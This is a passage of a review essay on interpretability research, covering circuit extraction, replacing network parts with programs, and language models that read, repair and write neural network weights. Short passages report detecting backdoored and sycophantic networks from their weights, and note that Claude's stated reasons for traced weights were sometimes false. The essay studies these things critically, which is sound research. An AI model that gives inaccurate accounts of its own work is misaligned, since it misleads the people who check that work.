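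- **Nonsense tasks.** The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed a female name with "when" and a male name with "is", with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", took about 10 nodes.
- **Lost attention.** In one original model, a head attended strongly to the name. In the extracted circuit, the same head attended equally to every token.
- **Changed roles.** One node was positive for male names in the original model but negative for female names in the circuit.
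- **Different behavior on new inputs.** In sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the last word should match the first name. The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Many of the circuits did this and were nearly always wrong when both names had the same gender. The original model was right on 81% of those sentences.

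The last problem also arose with the two XOR networks, but here the search started from the trained weights. There are so many ways to choose which nodes to freeze that the search can produce a circuit the model never used.

The replication set the removed nodes to zero instead of their average values because this gave smaller circuits. Its author acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the one for matching a pronoun to a name would have had around 100 nodes. This surprised one commenter, who had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits. Another commenter compared the results to searching through random pieces of metal until one works as a screw, and argued that this doesn't prove you can't learn a screw's purpose by looking at it. This is a fair point about the nonsense task, but it doesn't explain why nodes changed roles.

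Gao and colleagues had already said that their circuits don't fully meet the standards of causal scrubbing, but argued that freezing nodes at their averages should hurt a circuit more often than it helps. The result on the nonsense task makes this argument less reassuring. The bracket circuit has better support because it correctly predicted a mistake in the full model on inputs not used in the search. The replication's author also says that the results are evidence against the search method, not against training with sparse weights.

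A stricter test lets an adversary choose which supposedly irrelevant parts to remove. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built this test into a method for splitting up the weights of an ordinary 67-million-parameter language model. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Only a few pieces should matter for any given token, and removing any combination of the others should leave the output almost unchanged.

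The method succeeded only partly. The model's predictions changed by a KL divergence of 0.83 when the adversary had 20 steps to improve its choice, but by 25.3 when it had 160. Complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, because an adversary can also exploit random noise in unused parts of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough.

### How much of a language model has anyone replaced?

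No one seems to have published an experiment that replaces a substantial part of GPT-2, or of any larger language model, with hand-written weights. The closest experiments replace parts of a model with programs or descriptions written by language models.

Hayes and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, replacing the attention patterns of a quarter of the heads with Python programs. That is 36 heads in GPT-2 and 168 in Llama-3B. The programs replace only the query and key weights, which make up about 11% of GPT-2's 124 million weights, so replacing a quarter of the heads replaces about 3% of that model's weights. The rest of each head and all the MLP layers keep their trained weights.

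On six question-answering tests, the models did about as well as before with 30–40% of their heads replaced by programs. Hayes and colleagues also found that deleting the same heads did about as little harm until roughly half of them were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. These tests therefore can't show whether the programs for the first heads replaced are right, which casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. The rise in perplexity is better evidence, since in GPT-2 and Llama-3B the programs raised it less than deletion did at every level tested.

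Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried something similar with one MLP layer of Pythia 160M. They first trained a wider replacement layer with 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time. One language model wrote a short explanation of each feature, and another used the explanations to predict how active each feature should be. When these predictions replaced the real values, Pythia did about as badly as when the layer's output was set to zero.

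The explanations weren't specific enough to predict accurately which features should be active, though explanations this vague can still sound right to a reader. Even if the predictions correctly left inactive features off 99% of the time, they would wrongly turn on more than 300 of the 32,768 features, ten times as many as should be active. The actual figure was about 80%, so they wrongly turned on more than 6,000. Paulo and Belrose adjusted the predictions so that the right number of features were active, but this also turned off many of the correct ones.

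*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes features in GPT-2's attention heads with rules. It tests the rules by using them to predict whether a feature will be active, without putting them into the model.

Researchers have had more success with small edits, which test the idea from *Zoom In* that someone who understands a circuit can predict the effect of changing it. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the direction that one piece of a weight matrix writes, which altered the model's predictions of emoticons as intended. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), edits to individual components changed the tokens that the weights had indicated and left the other components' targets unchanged in 97% of cases. These edits show that the researchers know what a part affects, but not that anyone could write the part from scratch, because nearly all of its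 weights are still the trained ones.

### Could the test work for whole models?

The best reason for optimism is that networks may reuse a small number of designs. Rotational symmetry made the curve detectors much easier to understand, and repeated designs may do the same for language models. One of Gao and colleagues' circuits tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head finds that place by matching the name. This is nearly the same design as an induction head. Gao and colleagues hope that such designs appear in both sparse and ordinary models, so that researchers could learn from the small sparse models what to look for in large ones. The bracket mistake that both kinds of model make is some evidence that they share designs.

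Automation could make it practical to write programs for many attention heads. Hayes and colleagues used a language model to write programs for 1,664 heads in four models, at a cost of about $150. The programs fit the larger models better. The researchers suggest that heads may become more specialized as models grow, but the reason might just be that more heads in larger models mostly attend to the first token.

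Small errors add up, which is one reason for pessimism. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 16% at best. If each further quarter raised it by the same proportion, replacing all of them would raise it by about 81%. The real increase would almost certainly be larger, because the first quarter contained the heads that the programs fit best. Small weights cause a similar problem. Olah and colleagues left them out of the curve circuit and still got detectors that worked on drawings, but the adversary in Bushnaq and colleagues' test drastically changed a language model's output by removing only pieces that seemed unimportant.

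Heads may also be the wrong parts to replace. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, most of the pieces they found in the attention layers were spread over several heads, so a program written to replace one head would describe fragments of several computations.

Finally, a short description may not exist. Gao and colleagues consider it possible that capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Even if each part of a model is simple, a description of the whole could be very long. A model that can recall millions of facts has to store them in its weights, because facts such as people's birthdays can't be derived from a formula. Someone writing those weights by hand would need to look up every fact, although a description of the mechanism for storing and retrieving them might fit on a page. For that part of a model, a reasonable version of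 the test would have people write the mechanism and let a program fill in the facts.

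## Language models that write another network's weights

A general-purpose language model can also choose a network's weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read, repair and write the weights of other networks without gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which adjusts weights in many small steps. They called this weight-space programming. According to the researchers, Astra reasons about what each part of a network computes, or should compute, and changes the weights accordingly. A person taking the hand-writing test has to do something very similar.

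### Eight experiments with GPT-6 Astra

In some experiments, Astra saw only printed numbers. In others, it could run Python code on the weights, or run the network on a limited number of input batches. The researchers call each of these runs a forward pass.

| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | Nothing extra | 4 of 4 games |
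| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | Nothing extra | 3 of 3 shapes |
| Name a text model's language and find its copying heads | 7.2 million | Python | Language right in 6 of 6 attempts, heads exactly right in 3 of 3 models |
| Repair a car controller that gets stuck | 172,000 | One recorded failure | Success in all 1,024 test episodes |
| Write networks for three video games | 20,000 | The rules and source code | Better than networks trained for 100 million steps |
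| Write a network for Go on a 9×9 board | 1.5 million | Python, 0 to 50 forward passes | Beat two small trained networks with no passes and an equal-sized one with 50 |
| Tell which of two language models is sycophantic (agrees with whatever the user suggests) | 270 million | Python, then also attention patterns | 0 of 4 attempts from the weights, 3 of 3 pairs with attention patterns |
| Improve a language model's math | 800 million | Python, 50 forward passes | From 7.9% to 48.1% |

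Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that these results come from different techniques. Astra worked directly from printed weights only in networks with at most 172,000 weights, and every experiment on a real language model used Python. He argued that a single technique that could both write a small network from scratch and improve a large one would suggest a deep understanding of weights, but that two separate techniques don't. This seems right, so each result should be judged separately.

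The results for writing weights are mixed but strong. Astra's network for the game Breakout scored 517.4, compared with 25.3 for a network trained for 500 million steps. Its networks for Asterix and Seaquest scored lower than networks trained for that many steps. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that the Go network Astra wrote without any forward passes won 26% to 43% of its games against a trained network of equal size. The version written with 50 passes won 70% to 79%.

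Maier also points out that Astra got these results by designing a program, such as "work out where the ball will land and move the paddle there", and then translating it into weights. Tracr does the second step for RASP programs. Maier concludes that Astra's ability is real but is no evidence that it understands weights produced by training. He also notes that the post omits an obvious comparison with the same program written as ordinary code.

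### Textbook controllers in new weights

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated all eight experiments with Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on new networks. Most of the original results rested on one to four attempts, with no stated grading rules. Kundu wrote the grading rules for each experiment before its first call to the model and usually made three to five attempts per network. He also included ten networks with random, untrained weights, and Claude recognized all ten as untrained.

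One of the repairs was to a network for MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a car has to get out of a valley. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it must rock back and forth to gain speed. Kundu trained a network that always pushes right and never gets out. Claude received the weights, the game's code and one recorded failure, and replied with a list of changes that it could not test. With the changes from each of its five replies, the network got the car out in at least 99.9% of 1,024 episodes.

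Each reply set one hidden neuron to compute tanh(1000v), where v is the car's velocity (one reply used 10,000 instead of 1000). The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so a velocity of 0.01 gives almost exactly 1 and −0.01 gives almost exactly −1. The later weights turn a 1 into scores of −k for pushing left, 0 for doing nothing and k for pushing right, and a −1 reverses the signs. The car therefore always pushes in the direction it is already moving, which is the textbook solution.

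Claude had correctly diagnosed why the trained network always pushed right, but its repairs hardly used the trained mechanism. Four switched off the trained neurons, and the fifth left them in place but outweighed them. In LunarLander, where the trained network made the spacecraft hover and never land, all five repairs reproduced a landing program that comes with the game's software. The prompt mentioned that program in only one line, so Claude must have remembered it. The best repair landed between the flags 85.6% of the time, compared with 80.3% for the program.

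Claude also wrote control networks from all-zero weights. One of its networks for CartPole, in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, has only six nonzero numbers among its 4,610 weights. It pushes right when the following sum is positive and left when it is negative:

s = 1.0 × position + 1.7 × velocity + 19 × angle + 3.5 × turning speed

Suppose the cart is at rest in the middle and the pole leans right by 0.05. If the pole is turning back at a speed of 0.1, then s = 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.6, and the cart pushes right to get under it. If the pole is turning back at 0.4, then s = 0.95 − 1.4 = −0.45, and the cart pushes left to stop the pole from overshooting. All three of Claude's attempts got the full score of 500.

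Every control network that Claude repaired or wrote without feedback implements a known controller like these. Claude did much worse on Acrobot, a two-part arm that must swing itself up, for which it had no good formula. Its best network without feedback scored −172.8, while a briefly trained one scored −90.8. Claude reached −83.2 after watching its network play in 20 batches of episodes and revising the weights. With similar feedback on LunarLander, Claude moved away from the program it remembered and scored higher than that program does.

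The Go network, with 1,480,274 weights, took more work to build. Claude wrote weights that copied the positions of the stones from layer to layer and kept a running score for each of the 81 points on the board. Each layer added bonuses and penalties for patterns such as captures. A constant of 100 or 200 kept the scores positive so that ReLU didn't set them to zero.

A single neuron can detect the capture of a lone stone, which happens when no empty point is left next to the stone. Let e be 1 if an enemy stone is next to the point where the network might play, and 0 otherwise. Let f be the number of that stone's other neighboring points that the network's own stones don't occupy. Then ReLU(e − f) is 1 when the move captures the stone and 0 otherwise. Claude's networks use neurons with exact thresholds like this one, including for longer chains of stones.

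The network Claude wrote without running any forward passes won 93.8% and 87.5% of its games against two small trained networks and 85.2% against one of equal size. These opponents were weak, since a simple rule-based bot won 42.2% of its games against the largest. But the network correctly carried out a program of several layers, although Claude had never seen it play. Only 1.1% to 2.0% of the weights in Claude's Go networks are nonzero.

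### Two repairs of the same language model

The most widely discussed experiment concerned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. In Kundu's tests on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens in 93.3% of its answers. Every answer it finished was correct, so the easiest way to improve its score was to get it to stop before the limit.

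Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, went through the released logs and described how Astra did this:

1. It wrote four pairs of short texts. One text in each pair contained useful reasoning, and the other was a version that looped.
2. It ran the texts through the model and averaged the residual stream for each kind. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the loop direction u.
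3. It edited the MLPs in two middle layers. Each hidden neuron j adds a multiple of a fixed vector wⱼ to the residual stream, and Astra replaced wⱼ with wⱼ − α(uᵀwⱼ)u.

The number uᵀwⱼ measures how far the neuron pushes in the loop direction. If it is 0.2, then α = 1 reduces it to 0, and α = 6 changes it to 0.2 − 1.2 = −1, so the neuron pushes away from looping five times as hard as it pushed toward looping before. With α = 1 for every neuron in the two layers, accuracy on practice problems rose from about 9% to 33%. Using a random direction instead gave only 12.5%. Astra settled on α = 6 for 64 neurons in each layer, which gave 55%.

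Claude fixed the same fault at the output end of the network. It multiplied all the next-token scores by a constant (0.68 in the longest run), lowered the score of "Wait", which began most of the repetitions, and raised the score of the marker that ends the reasoning.

The first of these changes has the same effect as raising the sampling temperature. To choose a token, the software divides the scores by the temperature and applies softmax, so smaller scores make the choice more random. Suppose the token that continues a loop scores 2 higher than the only alternative. At the temperature in these tests, 0.6, its probability is 96.6%. If the scores shrink to 60% of their size, its probability falls to 88.1%, and the chance of choosing it ten times in a row falls from about 70% to 28%.

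Kundu therefore tested this part of the edit separately. It accounted for 28% of the improvement on MATH-500 but 94% of the improvement on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

Barry replaced most of Astra's search with a linear program, a standard method for finding the smallest total that satisfies a list of linear conditions. Every edited neuron changes only along u, so one number vⱼ per neuron specifies the edit. At any token, the edit moves the residual stream by v·h along u, where h lists the hidden neurons' values. Barry required v·h to be clearly negative at looping tokens and close to zero at productive ones. The program minimized the total size of the numbers in v, plus a penalty for each unmet condition.

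This tends to leave most neurons unchanged. For example, suppose two neurons have values h = (2, 1) at a looping token and h = (0, 1) at a productive one. If v·h must be at most −1 at the first token and within 0.1 of zero at the second, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is v = (−0.5, 0), which edits only the first neuron. In Qwen, Barry kept eight neurons per layer.

| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K (school math) | IFEval |
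|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 131,072 | 7.9% → 48.1% | 13.8% → 67.1% | 21.0% → 62.3% |
| Claude, 50 forward passes | 6,144 | 6.7% → 58.1% | 11.6% → 68.2% | 22.2% → 54.2% |
| Claude, temperature part only | 1,024 | 6.7% → 20.9% | 11.6% → 39.4% | 22.2% → 52.2% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 7.0% → 51.7% | 14.1% → 69.6% | 22.9% → 59.7% |
| Linear program, automatic direction | 16,271 | 7.0% → 47.8% | 14.1% → 65.4% | 22.9% → 60.4% |

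For the last row, Barry found the direction without a language model, using a simple repetition detector to label tokens as looping or productive. Both of his edits still used the two layers Astra had chosen.

### What a successful edit shows

Astra and Claude both fixed the looping, but with edits in different places. Claude considered removing a direction associated with looping inside the network, but decided against it because the direction it could measure also reflected ordinary reasoning and the difficulty of the problem. Kundu found that this direction was nearly perpendicular to the output directions Claude edited. Since both edits worked, success alone can't show that either model had found the cause of the looping.

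The random direction is better evidence for Astra's account. It had almost no effect, so the loop direction must have something to do with looping. But choosing the neurons and α took much less insight. Astra found them by trial and error over about eight hours, and a general-purpose solver did the same job in minutes. The useful idea was that the fault lies along one direction, and whoever sets up the linear program has to supply it. Similarly, in Reddy's model of induction heads, a person chose the structure and an automatic procedure found the numbers.

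In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, ZhiW and three co-authors (2026) showed that Astra's edit is a special case of activation steering, an established method that pushes a model's internal values along a fixed direction. They also noted that Astra's prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem. Kundu's prompt did not, but Claude still found the looping with its first batch of practice problems.

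In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) argued that a competent researcher would have repaired Qwen exactly the same way. He compared editing weights to editing a compiled program, which is possible but usually worse than changing the source code. Takehi and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply to him or Honnibal.

Goedecke's objection counts against calling the result superhuman, but not against crediting Astra with some understanding. A person who made the same edit would deserve some credit for knowing what was wrong and where to counteract it, though not for understanding how Qwen does mathematics. Both studies also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, and neither succeeded. Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that such edits can remove an obstacle but can't add an ability the model lacks. Sah's compiled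 arithmetic circuits did add an ability, but they ran beside the trained mechanism without changing it.

### Reading weights or recognizing them

A language model's repairs would be more convincing evidence of understanding if it could reliably read trained weights. The game-naming experiment seemed to show that a model could do this, but Goedecke thinks the task was fairly easy. The first layer had separate weights for every square of the game's grid, and the prompt labeled the inputs with names such as "agent" and "moving objects". Three lines of Python can calculate how strongly the network responds to each square, and the resulting map for Breakout has a line along the bottom, where the paddle moves.

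One commenter disagreed that these maps are obvious. Goedecke replied that they would be obvious to someone who knows which games researchers tend to use. Willison (2026) found in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that a much smaller model could also do this kind of reading without tools.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, designed a harder test. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of several image classifiers, about 125,000 for each, but no tools or class names. One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photographs. In the collection's standard class order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 stand for vehicles and the other six for animals. Claude identified the collection and found that the weights into the output layer separate these two groups.

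Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which doesn't change what the network can do. Claude found the new grouping but gave the outputs the names they have in the standard order. For example, it called output 2 "bird", although that output now stood for airplanes. Every class name Ahmed checked among the moved outputs was wrong. In another control, he scrambled the values within each array of weights, which left the network useless.

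| Version of the network | Network's accuracy | Claude's answer | Claude's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.36% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| Vehicles moved to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 | 82.37% | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| Weights scrambled | 7.78% | CIFAR-10, as a best guess | 45% |

Claude also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photographs. It named one output "frog", although the feature supporting that output fires most on trees. Ahmed concluded that Claude does accurate arithmetic near a network's input and output and fills in the meaning from familiar datasets. Most of his results come from single runs, and he tested a different model from the one in the original study.

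Kundu found a similar pattern. Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts to name a text model's language, although only one of the three models had learned English. But in all 15 attempts it found the model's main copying head, an induction head, by multiplying weight matrices much as Elhage and colleagues had done. It also picked out a sycophantic language model from the weights in all six attempts, a task Astra had failed. That test used only three pairs of models, and Claude had the table that links tokens to vectors, which may have made the task easier.

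Claude seems better at finding what the weights do than at guessing what the data meant, which may not be recoverable from the weights. The output layer doesn't show whether output 2 stands for birds or airplanes. A reader could only work that out by following the computation back to the pixels, and Ahmed found no sign that Claude did this.

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to read weights. They first taught it to predict the outputs of tiny transformers with about 2,000 weights. When it had to compute a whole MLP layer in one step, its accuracy stayed at 45%. A classifier that ignored the MLP's weights would have scored 45.1%, and the language model had learned this shortcut. The researchers then had it multiply by one weight matrix at a time and left the remaining steps to ordinary code, and its accuracy on new transformers reached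 99%.

Kabra and colleagues also trained a version to answer questions about defects and tested it on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a network give an attacker's chosen answer. The training examples contained no backdoors. Given one clean network and one with a basic backdoor, it ranked the second as more suspicious about 93% of the time. Across four kinds of backdoor, the figure was 81%. When training started from the version that could simulate transformers, the figure fell to 73%, so a model that can carry out a network's calculations can't necessarily identify what is unusual about the network. They acknowledge that their model detects statistical traces of a backdoor, not its mechanism.

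### Handwritten digits by the methods of the 1990s

In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Toumbourou, 2026), the language model Claude Fable 5.2 wrote an image classifier for MNIST, a task in which a network labels handwritten digits from 0 to 9. The model had to write code that set all 5,994 weights of a small convolutional network, without fitting, regression or searching. It had 50 steps, and after each one it saw the network's results on 10,000 training images, including a table of which digits the network mistook for which others.

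Three runs reached 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% on new images. Ordinary training gets to about the same accuracy after 50 steps. The best run went through several stages:

| Steps | What Claude worked on | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Line detectors and hand-drawn templates of the digits | 71% at step 1 |
| 4–18 | Detectors for features such as corners | 83% at step 18 |
| 19–30 | Measuring strokes | – |
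| 31–50 | A classifier rebuilt from the measurements, then adjusted | 89% at step 31, 91.3% at step 50 |

Toumbourou compares this with the image recognition systems of the 1990s, in which people designed the feature detectors by hand and trained only the classifier that used them. The first layer's line detectors closely resemble the edge filters that Olah wrote for the curve circuit.

The later steps fit the idea of hand-written weights less well. Claude used 22 of the 50 steps to take measurements. It can measure how often a detector fires by writing a network that answers "1" whenever the detector fires and "0" otherwise. The table of confusions then shows the detector's firing rate for each digit. Suppose a loop detector fires on 90% of zeros and 5% of ones. A standard statistical formula, the logarithm of the odds, gives the detector a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 toward "0" and ln(0.05/0.95)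 ≈ −2.9 toward "1".

All three runs used scores of this kind and followed Toumbourou's rules, but weights calculated from 10,000 images are partly learned from data. The first network, at 71%, better shows what Claude could write from its knowledge of digits alone.

### When no person has followed the weights

When people wrote weights by hand, it was safe to assume they had some reason for each one. A language model also gives reasons for the weights it writes, but they may not be why the weights work. Ahmed checked some of Claude's claims about what it had traced through a network and found that several were false. A language model's explanations therefore need the same tests as a person's.

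So far, people have mostly been able to understand the weights after a language model has written them. Kundu could describe the Go network layer by layer, because Claude had written code that built it from recognizable pieces. Barry reduced the Qwen edit to one direction and a short list of numbers. Someone who reads the CartPole formula can understand the controller well enough to predict that changing 19 to −19 will make it push the cart out from under a falling pole.

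The more a network depends on changes that a model kept only because they raised the score, the less its success shows about anyone's understanding. This matters when a model revises the weights many times. With feedback, Claude's networks for an Atari version of Breakout grew to 621 and 739 nonzero weights, and two runs under the same conditions scored 184.7 and 92.1. Some of the changes had a clear reason. For example, Claude worked out that the paddle was overshooting because it moved too far in one step to stop within the narrow range intended. Others may have been kept only because the score went up, which is also why weights are kept in ordinary training.

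None of these experiments required a language model to reproduce the mechanism of a trained network. The model had either to solve a task by any method or to remove a fault. A closer version of the original test would remove one part of a trained network and have a language model write a replacement, along with a short description of how the part works. A person or a second model would then write the part again from the description alone, and researchers would run the substitution test on both versions. If only the first version worked, the model could write the part but had not explained it. Paulo and Belrose's experiment partly tested this idea, and its descriptions were too vague to stand in for the original layer.
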